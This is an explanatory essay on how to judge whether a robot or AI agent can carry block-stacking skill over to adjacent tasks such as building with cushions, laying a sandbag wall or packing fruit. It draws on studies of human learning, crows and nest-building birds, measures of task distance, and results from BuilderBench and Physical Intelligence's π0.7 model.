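In *Transfer on Trial*, the book that contains Detterman's chapter, the psychologists Earl Butterfield and James Greeno reject his conclusion and argue that transfer is real and fundamental to complex thinking. Bransford and Schwartz accepted that people often fail to apply what they know to a new problem, but thought that researchers had been testing for transfer in the wrong way.

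In most transfer experiments, people face the new problem with no books or colleagues to consult and no chance to revise a first attempt. Bransford and Schwartz call this *sequestered problem solving*, after the isolation of juries. They propose also testing *preparation for future learning*, which is how quickly or how well people learn the new task when they have the means to learn it. Employers, for example, expect a new graduate to learn the job, not to know all of it on the first day.

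The two kinds of test can give different results for the same people. Bransford and Schwartz cite research by Singley and Anderson on people who had learned one text editor and then moved to another. Their earlier experience helped much more on the second day than on the first, so a one-day test would have missed most of the benefit.

Bransford and Schwartz found a similar effect in their own experiment. One group of students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while another summarised a textbook chapter about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture and tried to predict the results of a new experiment. The students who had worked with the data did much better. A third group worked with the data twice but heard no lecture, and did very poorly, which suggests that working with the data had helped the first group by preparing them to learn from the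 lecture.

Bransford and Schwartz's other main example is less convincing. They asked fifth graders and college students to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction, and neither group came close to an adequate plan. But when the students listed questions they wanted to research, the fifth graders asked things like how big eagles are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and predators. Bransford and Schwartz infer that the college students were better prepared to learn. That is plausible, but the study measured the quality of the students' questions rather than how fast they learned.

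Measuring learning also makes success easier to claim, since almost anybody can learn to lay sandbags eventually, so the comparison with people who lack the earlier skill is essential. If *N*₀ is the number of attempts that people without the skill need to reach some standard, and *N*₁ is the number that people with it need, the saving is

(*N*₀ − *N*₁) / *N*₀.

Suppose people who have hardly ever stacked blocks take ten attempts to build a sandbag wall that holds back water, and practised block builders take six. The saving is 40%, even if everyone's first wall leaked. A negative saving would mean that experience with blocks had made learning harder.

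How people learned the first task also matters. Bransford and Schwartz cite Charles Judd's 1908 experiments, in which people threw darts at underwater targets. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the targets appeared to be in the wrong place. The experiments showed that understanding was more useful than copying a fixed procedure. Seeing an idea in several contexts can also help, because knowledge learned in only one context can stay tied to it. By the same reasoning, somebody who knows why towers fall and has built them from many kinds of object should learn to build with sandbags faster than somebody who has only perfected one routine with one set of blocks.

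### What people bring to a building task

People begin learning about stacking as babies. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (2022) summarises findings by the psychologist Renée Baillargeon on how infants judge whether one block will stay on another. At 3 months, they expect any two blocks that touch to be stable. By about 5 months, they expect a block to stay up only if it is on top of the other, and by 6.5 months they consider how much the blocks overlap. At 12.5 months they also consider the blocks' shapes and how their mass is distributed, which is close to the centre-of-mass rule.

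By adulthood, most people have made beds, sat on cushions and carried peaches home without crushing them. Many built cushion forts as children, so they have already practised one of the three tasks. If people outperform a robot that has only handled blocks, the reason may be experience rather than flexibility. Sandbags allow a fairer comparison because far fewer people have built a wall with them.

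In *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (2018), 27 adult volunteers tried to keep simulated towers standing by gluing blocks together. Each did 144 trials in an hour. They tended to work from top to bottom, the same order as the stability check for block towers, and they took longer before the first gluing than before later ones, which suggests they did much of their planning at the start. For *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk* (2019), researchers measured how hard each structure was to build by timing 20 people as they worked with one-inch wooden blocks.

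Both studies used rigid blocks, so they can't show whether skill with blocks carries over to softer materials. Testing that would require the same people to build with both, and a comparison group that had not practised with blocks. Flood-fighting manuals offer a little indirect evidence. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers presumably spells out how to fill, fold and stamp sandbags because many first-time builders would not think of these steps, even though most have played with blocks.

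### Crows and traps

Researchers often use transfer to find out whether an animal understands a task or has only learned what to do. In the trap-tube task, for example, an animal has to get food out of a horizontal tube without letting it fall into a hole in the tube. It could learn to do this by memorising which end to use or by avoiding a coloured rim, so researchers change those details and see whether it still succeeds.

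Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, gave a version of the task with two traps to six crows, members of a species that makes tools in the wild. Three crows learned to solve it, and continued to avoid the trap after the researchers removed irrelevant features such as a blue rim around the hole. The same three then solved the trap-table, where a crow has to choose between two pieces of food, one of which is behind a trap. The table looks quite different from the tube, but in both cases the crow must avoid pulling food into a hole. Apes often struggle to make this switch when they use tools, according to Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*

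Only three crows had succeeded, so the researchers checked two other explanations. The crows might have had an instinct to avoid holes, but none of eight crows that had never seen the tube did better than chance on the trap-table. The successful crows might also have learned to avoid any hole near food, but they showed no clear preference for either end when the researchers turned the tube upside down, so that the hole was above the food and harmless.

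The eight failures also bear on a third possibility, that the three successful crows were cleverer than the rest and would have solved the table without practice on the tube. If half of all crows could solve it without practice, the chance of all eight failing would be only 1 in 256. If a quarter could, it would be about 1 in 10. Practice with the tube probably did help, but the study is too small to be sure.

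In the same study, the crows failed with a tube that Taylor describes as having two holes, only one of which had a base that would trap the food. They had learned that food is lost in holes, but apparently not that it falls and needs something beneath it to catch it.

A second set of experiments led to a similar conclusion. Crows that had learned to push down a platform with their beaks began dropping stones on it once it was out of reach. But another group of crows, given a choice between heavy objects that would work the platform and light ones that wouldn't, showed no preference. The crows seemed to have carried over the idea of touching the platform but not the idea of pushing it hard enough.

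Taylor, who led the original trap-tube study, now sees no evidence that these crows reason about unseen causes such as gravity and force. But he thinks it is too early to conclude that they can't, because animals' performance can depend heavily on how researchers design the task. For instance, animals did considerably better at the trap-tube when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away.

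Crows also show why a first attempt can be a poor measure of ability. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) gave crows a tube of water with food floating out of reach. The crows did not drop in stones to raise the water unprompted, but they quickly learned to do it, and to choose objects that worked. When the link between object and reward was arbitrary, they did not learn which objects to choose, so they seem to have done more than remember which choices had been rewarded. Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) later cast doubt on some of the evidence that crows could tell useful objects from useless ones, and found no support for the idea that they infer hidden causes.

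A robot might do well with cushions for equally narrow reasons, such as a habit of measuring the stack before placing each one. That habit would also help it build with sandbags, but it would not lead the robot to give a sandbag wall a broad base.

### Birds and unfamiliar nest material

Nest building is closer to the tasks in question, because a bird has to make a structure that holds together from whatever it can find. In the laboratory, zebra finches will build with string, wool, paper or coconut fibre, according to *Adding the neuro to cognition*, a review of research on learning in birds.

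Bailey, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Physical cognition*, gave 24 male zebra finches 100 pieces of either stiff or flexible string to start a nest. They then offered each bird both kinds and recorded its first ten choices. Birds that had started with flexible string chose stiff string 88% of the time, while those that had started with stiff string had no preference. After building a complete nest with one kind or the other, the birds as a group chose stiff string 89% of the time, up from 70%.

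The stiff string seems to have been the better material. Birds needed an average of 469 pieces of it to build a nest with a roof, compared with 800 pieces of flexible string, although these averages come from only 14 nests. As they built, the birds apparently learned something about how the string behaved, and so changed which kind they chose.

Experience can also make a builder less willing to try new materials. Bailey and colleagues describe earlier research in which young village weaverbirds tried to build with toothpicks. As the birds gained experience, they became better at cutting and weaving but rejected toothpicks, string and raffia, even when they had nothing else to build with.

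None of this shows a bird moving to a different kind of task, because building a nest from string is the same kind of task as building one from grass. *The role of cognition in nesting* also cautions that some nesting behaviour may involve no learning or problem solving. Birds may also choose a material for reasons unrelated to structure. In *Social learning in nest-building birds*, first-time builders copied the colour of material that familiar birds had chosen, even though the colour made no difference to how well the nest held together. The finches' growing preference for stiff string is better evidence of learning about materials, but it took hundreds of pieces of string to develop fully.

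### A fair human standard

It would be unfair to fail a robot for not building a good sandbag wall at the first attempt if most people couldn't either. A fair test would compare the robot with people who are skilled with blocks but have not practised the new task, and would judge first attempts separately from learning.

The relevant figure for first attempts is the share of these people who succeed with no demonstration or hint. The tumour experiments suggest that this share could be low when the useful idea is hard to recognise, as with leaving a sandbag half empty. It should be higher when the resemblance to blocks is plain, as with placing one cushion squarely on another. If testers give the robot a hint, they should compare its results with those of people who had the same hint.

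Learning can be measured by how many attempts people need to reach a set standard, and how many fewer they need because of their experience with blocks. People may look most impressive on this measure. A person whose first cushion tower topples can see what went wrong and try a wider base or brace the next tower against a wall. A robot that failed at first but improved as quickly as people did would match them on learning.

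Cushions are well suited to measuring learning, because a bad stack soon leans or falls. But many adults have some practice with them, so a person's "first" attempt is hard to interpret. Sandbags are better for comparing first attempts, but people can learn from a failed wall only if someone tests it with water and lets them try again. People have a lifetime's experience of how fruit bruises, and the bruise from a careless squeeze may not appear for hours. Both people and robots would need to see the bruised fruit before packing the next crate, or the test would measure only what they already knew.

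## How can one tell whether a new task is adjacent?

Comparing a robot with skilled block builders is useful only if the new task is different enough from block stacking that the old routine won't be enough, but similar enough that skill with blocks still makes a difference.

Changing the colour of the blocks tests a robot's robustness, but the new task is too near the old one to count as adjacent, because the robot can move exactly as before. Some robotics papers nevertheless count tasks like this as unseen. *Learning Action Manifold with Multi-view Latent Priors for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a zero-shot test with four tasks, which include stacking a red block on a blue or green one and placing a blue cylinder on a red block. The combinations of colour and object were new, but the researchers kept the basic movement the same. The robot has to work out which objects the instruction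 refers to, sometimes with other objects present, but it doesn't have to build anything in a new way.

Tuning a violin is too far from stacking blocks to count as adjacent. It requires hearing small differences in pitch and turning a peg slightly without snapping the string. Nearly every block-stacking robot would fail, including those that adapt well to new building materials, so the test would not separate flexible robots from inflexible ones. A robot that tuned a violin with no preparation would be more impressive than one that built with cushions, but a robot that passed would most likely have learned about pitch elsewhere, and the test would have measured that separate skill.

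### Identical elements

In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth, who ran the experiments on judging areas, offered one measure of the distance between tasks. They suggested that practice at one task improves another only where the two have identical elements. Someone who has practised on rectangles might judge a triangle by comparing it with a rectangle of known size, and that size is then an element of both tasks. The National Academies explain that the elements are supposed to be specific facts and skills, such as the skill of writing letters, which is also used in writing words.

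Whether a new task counts as adjacent depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Stacking a block and packing an orange both involve finding, gripping, lifting, carrying and setting down an object, so by this count the two tasks are identical. If we describe each step by the force and release height it needs, they may have no steps in common. Thorndike and Woodworth divided tasks very finely. They thought people could become good at judging one size of area without becoming equally good at judging a slightly larger one.

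The theory also leaves out the learner, a weakness the National Academies point out. Under the theory, packing oranges is equally close to block stacking whether the learner understands balance or has only memorised the movements.

### Nine dimensions of transfer

A century after those experiments, psychologists still disagreed about whether people carry skills over to distant tasks. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blamed the disagreement on comparing studies that differed in many ways at once. They proposed nine dimensions for describing any such transfer.

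Three of the dimensions concern what the person transfers: the kind of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the change in performance researchers look for (such as speed or accuracy), and how much the person has to remember. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality (such as writing or working by hand). Because studies differ on so many dimensions, Barnett and Ceci thought it was a mistake to look for a single figure for how much far transfer occurs.

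The memory dimension helps explain why a hint made such a difference in the tumour experiments. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarises Barnett and Ceci's view that transfer is most likely when it demands little of memory, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when a person applies a deep principle to a specific task. A tester can therefore bring a task nearer just by changing the instructions.

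The scheme was made for people, and much of it has little bearing on robots. None of its nine dimensions deals directly with how a material behaves. If we ask a robot to build with cushions in the same laboratory on the same afternoon, the setting, the time and the people present are unchanged. The task would count as near on those dimensions, even though the robot's routine for blocks will fail.

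Researchers also disagree about what counts as context. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* notes that in memory research it often means the physical surroundings, such as being underwater or on land, while in research on movement it usually means the constraints of the task and the training setting. So "far transfer" may refer to quite different things in two studies that both report it.

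### Chollet's generalization difficulty

Chollet avoids lists of dimensions by comparing computer programs. He defines the generalization difficulty of a task as

GD = *H*(Sol | TrainSol) / *H*(Sol).

The terms have the following meanings:

- Sol is the shortest program that does the task to a chosen standard when tested.
- TrainSol is the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in training.
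- *H*(Sol) is the algorithmic complexity of Sol, meaning the length of the shortest program that outputs it.
- *H*(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol when it has TrainSol to work from.

The result lies between 0 and 1. Chollet describes it as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the share left unexplained. To measure the distance between two tasks, he replaces TrainSol with the shortest solution to the base task.

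Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for stacking blocks is 500 bits long and the shortest for stacking cushions is 800 bits. If it takes 350 bits to turn the block program into the cushion program, the difficulty is 350/800, or about 0.44. The reverse change might take only 50 bits, a difficulty of 50/500, or 0.10, because the cushion program already measures the pile before each placement. Stacking blocks of another colour has a difficulty of 0 if the block program ignores colour, and tuning a violin has a difficulty close to 1.

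Whether a task counts as adjacent depends partly on the standard chosen. The block program might manage a pile of two cushions without any changes but need several changes to manage a pile of five.

Chollet argues that the shortest program has thrown away information it may need later, so it can generalise poorly, even though people usually expect simple rules to generalise well. He imagines points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it gives the wrong answer for the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Similarly, the shortest program for building with blocks would not measure the tower after each placement, because blocks don't sink, but building with cushions requires that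 step.

Chollet also defines a developer-aware version of the difficulty measure, in which the program that produces Sol can use everything built into the system before training. If an engineer has already added a rule about foam, less of the cushion program remains to be found, so the difficulty is lower. This version fits the stricter meaning of "unprepared".

Nobody can calculate these numbers in general, because no method always finds the shortest program. A tester can only write a short program and know that the shortest is at most that long. Length is also an imperfect guide to how hard something is to discover. "Fill the bag halfway" adds very little to a program, but a robot might take a long time to think of it.

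### How roboticists sort new tasks

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives roboticists a practical way to sort changes to a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, by what they affect. A change is *visual* if it alters the robot's first camera images, as when the plate is another colour; *semantic* if it alters the instruction, as when the robot is asked for "the orange object"; and *behavioural* if an expert would have to act differently, as when the carrot looks the same but weighs more. One change can be of several kinds at once, so there are seven possible combinations, which the taxonomy divides into 22 narrower axes.

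The behavioural label separates cushions from coloured blocks, because an expert would handle coloured blocks just as before. But it doesn't measure how much the behaviour has to change. Replacing a carrot with a zucchini and replacing a block with a cushion both fall on the "new object" axis. The taxonomy also concentrates on single changes. Moving from picking up a plate to pushing a cup counts as two changes, and building a sandbag wall changes the objects, the movements and the purpose at once.

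Gao and colleagues tested whether robots that handled one change well also handled others well. The average correlation was 0.84 between purely visual changes, 0.87 between changes that affected both instruction and behaviour, and only 0.02 between changes from different categories. This suggests that no single kind of distance makes every new task harder, although the correlations come from only a few models. Even within the semantic category the average was −0.07, perhaps because recognising a reworded instruction and knowing an object's properties require different kinds of reasoning.

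Other recent papers vary the tasks in different ways. *APT* (2026) uses separate sets of pick-and-place tasks for familiar objects, new objects, new containers, and new objects in new surroundings. *RDT2* (2026) changes the robot's body, the scene, the object and the instruction together, but tests basic skills such as picking, wiping and shaking, so a robot can face four kinds of novelty and still need only a simple skill. *Colosseum V2* (2026) applies 19 controlled changes, grouped under vision, language and action, to 28 simulated tasks.

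A test's label can make a task sound newer than it is. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) tests what it calls motion generalization by pairing a familiar instruction, such as opening the top drawer of a cabinet, with a compatible scene it was not paired with in training. The robot must adjust its movements to a different kitchen, but opening a drawer is not a new kind of task.

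AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark used in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025), comes closer to adjacent tasks. According to *Decompose and Recompose* (2026), it has 23 unseen tasks at two levels of difficulty. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) also sorts unseen tasks into two levels, separating tasks similar to those in training from tasks with no similar objects or motions. A sandbag wall would be hard to rate on such a scale, because a system trained to stack blocks would have practised lifting and placing but not stamping on a bag.

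*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) proposes sorting tasks by what the robot has to learn from an example: which known routine to use, how to combine known rules, or a new rule. This works quite well for a sandbag wall, where staggering the joints might combine familiar ideas about position and support, but leaving the bags half empty would probably be a new rule. Some steps in building the wall are therefore closer to block stacking than others.

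### A theory of tasks

These schemes describe tasks that somebody has already chosen. In *FraMoTEC*, Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues argue that AI also needs a theory of tasks that would help testers construct new ones. Engineers in other fields often know which properties of a task matter and can vary them methodically, whereas AI researchers mostly pick tasks case by case. The theory would let testers compare tasks, describe them more or less abstractly, break them into parts, and build new ones by combining and varying old ones. It would also let them estimate the time and energy a task requires and the consequences of errors, and describe complexity through measurable properties such as how long feedback takes.

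Their prototype software builds simulated tasks from parts. In one example, a car has to cross a finish line as fast as possible without running out of fuel. Requiring the car to stop between two points turns the race into a parking task. The tester can then add friction, air resistance or a second dimension, and knows exactly what has changed each time.

The same approach would work for cushions. In the simple model of a cushion stack, a block is a very stiff cushion. Five half-kilogram cushions with a stiffness of 250 N/m lose 19.6 cm of height. At 2,500 N/m they would lose about 2 cm, and at 25,000 N/m about 2 mm. A tester could start with the stiffest cushions and try softer ones until the robot failed. This would show how far the robot's skill extends, which a single attempt with sofa cushions cannot do. The prototype's built-in physics covers only simple motion along a line, so the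 tester would first have to add rules for how foam compresses.

### Scoring cushions, sandbags and fruit

In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues give a general way to measure the distance between tasks. The tester chooses properties, scores each task on each one, and combines the differences, for instance by adding them. For the three building and packing jobs, four useful properties are the material, the motions, the goal, and the feedback the robot gets about its mistakes. The table shows how much each property changes from block stacking, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 3 (a very large change).

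| New task | Material | Motion | Goal | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of another colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building with cushions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Packing a crate of fruit | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Building a sandbag wall | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Tuning a violin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Of the three jobs, building with cushions scores highest for material because cushions keep moving under load, whereas sandbags settle and fruit mostly keeps its shape. Sandbags score highest for motion because the robot has to fill, fold and stamp them. The goal stays the same with cushions, gains a second requirement with sandbags, and changes completely with fruit. Feedback is slowest with fruit because bruises show late. These scores are judgements, and another tester might reasonably change several of them by a point.

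If every property counts equally, adding the scores makes cushions the nearest of the three and sandbags the farthest. Other weights change the order. If material counts three times as much as the other properties, the totals are 10 for fruit, 11 for cushions and 13 for sandbags, so fruit is nearest. If goal and feedback count double, fruit is farthest, with 14 against 13 for sandbags and 6 for cushions. Cushions are the better first test of whether a robot can cope with unfamiliar materials, while fruit better tests whether it can pursue a different goal when mistakes don't show immediately.

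A trial can help show whether a task is adjacent, since the totals don't settle it. The task is too near if a program that only repeats the block routine succeeds at it, and probably too far if practice with blocks doesn't help people learn it at all. Nobody seems to have run this trial for cushions, sandbags or fruit.

### Near for one robot, far for another

These scores are all for a robot that has learned to stack blocks and little else. According to Bieger and colleagues, a task's score on a property can depend on the system as well as the task, so two tasks can be further apart for one robot than for another.

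A robot that has only folded laundry and piled up towels has already handled things that sag and piles that sink when it adds to them. Measured from laundry, building with cushions might score 1 for material, 1 for motion, 1 for goal and 0 for feedback, a total of 3. Stacking wooden blocks might score 3, 2, 1 and 1, a total of 7. Cushions are therefore closer than blocks to this robot's past work, and a neat cushion tower would be weaker evidence of flexibility than the same tower from a robot that had handled only blocks.

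Suppose the laundry robot also learns to stack blocks. Cushions are 5 points from blocks but only 3 from laundry. A tester should use the smaller distance, the one to the closest task the robot has practised, whatever its makers call its main job. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this. The method retrieves tasks from the robot's training data and uses an AI model that can interpret images and text to compare them with the test task. The model is told to distinguish changes of appearance from changes that require new physical motion.

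It is harder to tell whether a task is adjacent when the training data is very large. Gao and colleagues recorded 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task in the room where they would run the tests, and defined every change relative to those. This gave them a clear starting point, but the robots had also learned from a much larger collection of recordings, and a task that was new relative to the demonstrations could still resemble something in that collection.

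## How do today's AI agents and robots do on tasks they have not practised?

A system that stacks blocks well still fails to build some structures, because they require an idea that ordinary stacking doesn't. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 building tasks for AI agents that control a simulated robot arm, and many of them require such an idea. The agent receives a list of points where the centres of certain cubes should end up. It can try to build the structure, see what happens and start again.

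### The T-block and other puzzles

The T-block looks like one of the easiest tasks. One cube stands on the table, and two more must sit side by side on top of it. Many people picture all three facing the same way. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so in that arrangement the centre of each upper cube is 2 cm from the lower cube's centre, exactly above its edge. By the centre-of-mass rule, each upper cube is on the verge of tipping off.

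The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees, so that two of its corners point out under the upper cubes. Each corner is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 cm from the middle, which leaves the centres of the upper cubes safely above the lower one. In general, after a turn of *θ* degrees (up to 45), the distance from each of those centres to the nearest edge of the lower cube is

2(1 − cos *θ*) cm.

That is 0.27 cm at 30 degrees and 0.59 cm at 45 degrees. Since any turn helps, an agent could find the answer by trying different angles, without working it out beforehand.

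In another puzzle, the robot has to place four cubes around a central point, one in each compass direction. If the cubes all face north, they overlap unless their centres are at least 4 cm from that point, and the target positions are closer than that. If the cubes are turned by 45 degrees, the sides of neighbouring cubes face each other, and the cubes fit as long as their centres are at least 2.83 cm from the point. The robot's two-fingered gripper can't set the last cube down between the others, so the robot has to nudge it into place.

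The leaning tower takes more planning. Seven cubes form a tower that leans to one side. The robot has to hold up each overhanging cube with a temporary support, add counterweights on the other side, then remove the support and reuse it. Two spare cubes start on the floor for this purpose.

These puzzles still involve building with rigid blocks, which is closer to ordinary stacking than building with cushions is, so they don't count as adjacent tasks. But a robot can't solve them by repeating its routine, so they test whether an agent can find a new method when the old one fails.

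### How the agents did

Ghugare and colleagues tested three language models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each at its highest reasoning setting, without training them on building tasks. At every step, each model received a table of every cube's position and angle, and it could reply with ready-made commands, such as one that picks up a cube and places it at a chosen point and angle. The models therefore needed hardly any skill at controlling an arm.

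Each model worked in two ways. In one, it had a single attempt and wrote out its reasoning before each action. In the other, called Reflexion, it had three attempts and kept notes on its mistakes and plans that it could consult later.

The agents that kept notes succeeded at more than 90% of the easy tasks on average. These were tasks that an ordinary program could do by combining picking and placing, such as stacking cubes in a column. On the 27 hard tasks, almost every agent scored zero. The paper is inconsistent about the exceptions. According to the abstract, no agent succeeded at any non-trivial task, but there is a single exception in the main text, and according to a chart caption, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at two of the 27 when working with notes.

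Each agent had only one run at each task, because runs cost money. An agent that solves the T-block one time in ten would probably have failed it here. The overall result is more reliable than the result for any one puzzle, because it covers 162 combinations of agent and hard task, with three models each working in two ways. If each combination had a one-in-ten chance of success, we would expect about 16 successes, far more than the paper reports.

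Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe Claude Opus 4.6's three attempts at the T-block in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. It placed an upper cube with half its width over the lower one, and the cube slid off. Its notes correctly listed the small overlap as the problem, but then included the idea that the two upper cubes might steady each other once both were in place. That idea is wrong because each cube would tip outwards, away from the other.

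By the third attempt, the agent had settled for holding one of the upper cubes in the gripper. It wrote in its notes that two cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve. It listed "wedging" and "angling" as possible creative solutions but dismissed them as unlikely, although it could have turned the lower cube with one command.

Similarly, with the four cubes, the agent blamed its errors in its notes on one of the two ways of gripping a cube, but never checked whether that was true. In a third puzzle, the target positions for two cubes were in mid-air, 6 cm and 10 cm above the table. The robot can solve this by gripping both cubes at once and holding them there. The agent suggested in its notes that an invisible block might be supporting the structure, although cubes it had already released at that spot had come to rest on the table.

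Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is that they fail to explore. The agents kept choosing whatever action seemed most likely to finish the task at once, and hardly ever tried something just to learn from the result. They also sometimes planned badly, for instance by trying to put a cube where there was already one, and they rarely used small movements such as nudges.

### Is that a fair account of the failures?

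The agents worked from tables of numbers and might have done better with pictures. Ghugare and colleagues accept that this criticism has some force, but point out that the same agents built easy structures with up to nine cubes from the same kind of table. That answers only part of the criticism. An agent can build a straight tower by adding 4 cm to the height each time, but to solve the T-block it has to work out how a turned square sits under two others, which is much easier to see in a picture.

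The agents had time to experiment. According to Claude's notes on a leaning staircase of nine cubes, an attempt lasted 54 simulated seconds and each placement took about 2.8 seconds. That allowed about 19 placements per attempt, enough to build the structure twice. Limited memory may have hurt them more. An agent that kept notes could consult only its last five steps in full, so it lost anything earlier that it had not written down.

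It is also unclear how well people would do. Ghugare and colleagues built most of the structures themselves with the same commands, to check the tasks were possible. They had the advantage of having designed the puzzles, but they too failed to build a few of the structures. A fair comparison would give newcomers three attempts each. Few people solved the tumour puzzle described earlier without help, so many newcomers might also begin with the unstable T. But unlike the students who worked on that puzzle, they would see their attempt fail and might then try other angles.

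Agents that learned entirely by trial and error did worse than the language models. Ghugare and colleagues trained several such programs on tasks with up to four cubes, and none succeeded once the structures became more complex. In another experiment, they let programs explore the simulator without telling them which structures they would later have to build, which is close to what the criterion requires. The best program learned to complete both one-cube tasks, but success on three-cube tasks was negligible.

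The language-model results date from about March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Ghugare and colleagues have set up a public leaderboard for new results. They expect that solutions to the puzzles may leak into the training data of later models, so a future agent that turns the lower cube immediately may have learned the trick from that data instead of working it out.

### Robots that trained for the new task

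Real robots must cope with friction, imperfect cameras and grippers that slip, so their tests usually involve simpler ideas and harder movements. It has also become more difficult to tell what they have practised. When Lee and colleagues tested robot stacking in 2021, they knew exactly which shapes each controller had trained on. Many robots now run on a *robot foundation model*, a large model that learns from many robots and tasks and turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its makers may not know everything in its training data.

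In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried a set of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics". The challenges included going through a self-closing door, using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The company reports an average success rate of 52% in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Counting partial progress, the robots completed an average of 72% of each task.

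The company prepared for these tasks once it knew what they were, collecting data for each one and fine-tuning its model on it. Most tasks took less than nine hours of data, and the sock took about eight. Somebody else had chosen the tasks, which made it harder for the company to pick ones that suited its robots.

The results are better evidence of transfer. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary model for interpreting images and text that lacked the earlier robot training. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. So the robot training seems to have made the new tasks much easier to learn, an effect Bransford and Schwartz called preparation for future learning. The same approach might produce a robot that learned to lay sandbags in a day, but it would not show what the robot could do before it had practised.

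### The air fryer

In 2026, Physical Intelligence ran a test that comes closer to the criterion. It asked a robot running its model π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. π0.7 can follow an instruction for a whole task, an instruction for the next step, or a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image model generates these pictures while the robot works.

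With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person coached it by giving step-by-step instructions as it worked, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

The company then used the coach's instructions from several sessions to fine-tune a model that issues such instructions automatically. With this model, the robot could load the air fryer without a person instructing it. The technical paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that, over five tasks, this worked roughly as well as live coaching. The company did not have to collect more data by guiding the arms by hand. But by then the system had trained on the task, so its success no longer counts as success on a task it was unprepared for.

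When a person coaches a robot, the person decides what to do next, and the robot has to recognise the drawer, grasp an unfamiliar handle and pull the right way. Earlier models from the same company did very poorly even with a coach, so following the instructions is an achievement. But coaching provides far more help than students got in the tumour experiments, where the only hint was that a story might be useful. If a coach told a robot to fill each sandbag halfway and fold the end under, the robot might lay a good wall, but the coach would have supplied most of the ideas needed to build with sandbags rather than blocks.

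To check how new the task was, Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two episodes in which a robot in a home handled the basket of an air fryer. It also found a recording of another type of robot with an air fryer in a public collection called DROID. The company says all three were quite different from what its robot did in the test.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes that description. In the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is much like loading a sweet potato.

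The test's scoring supports The Decoder's point. The robot earned one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in the basket and closing the air fryer. The DROID recording covers opening the drawer and putting something in, one of the home episodes covers pushing the basket back, and picking up small objects is among the most common things robots practise. So the training data contained something similar to every step, but the robot still had to combine the steps with a different body and a different object, and it couldn't do that reliably until someone told it the order.

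Physical Intelligence acknowledges in the paper that, with so much data, it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations. It argues that remixing is the essence of generalization, and that a user who wants the potato cooked won't care where the skill came from. That is reasonable for a user, but a tester needs to know how much of the skill the robot already had, because a robot that has seen every step of a task has less to work out.

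### Shorter new tasks

π0.7 did not need a coach for everything. The paper describes short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones. The robot could do these from a plain instruction. The company puts success rates for unseen tasks, and for familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, at 60% to 80%. On tasks in the training data, they are often above 90%.

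This ability may depend partly on the variety of the training data. The company trained one version of the model without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on the new tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. This fits the idea, mentioned earlier in connection with people, that knowledge gained in several contexts is less likely to stay tied to one of them. But the most varied data may also have contained the episodes most similar to the test tasks, in which case removing it also took away useful practice.

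The company also tested whether the robot could go against its habits. Its training data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to carry on as they had in training. A robot moving from blocks to sandbags also has to drop some habits, such as preferring firm, full units, but it might have to work out which ones for itself, whereas π0.7 was told exactly what to do differently.

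### A familiar task with a new body

The most carefully measured result for π0.7 involved folding a T-shirt. The company had collected its folding data mainly on a small robot with two light arms, then tested the model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial machines. It had no data of these arms folding any laundry. Guided by the generated pictures, the robot folded the shirt in 80% of attempts.

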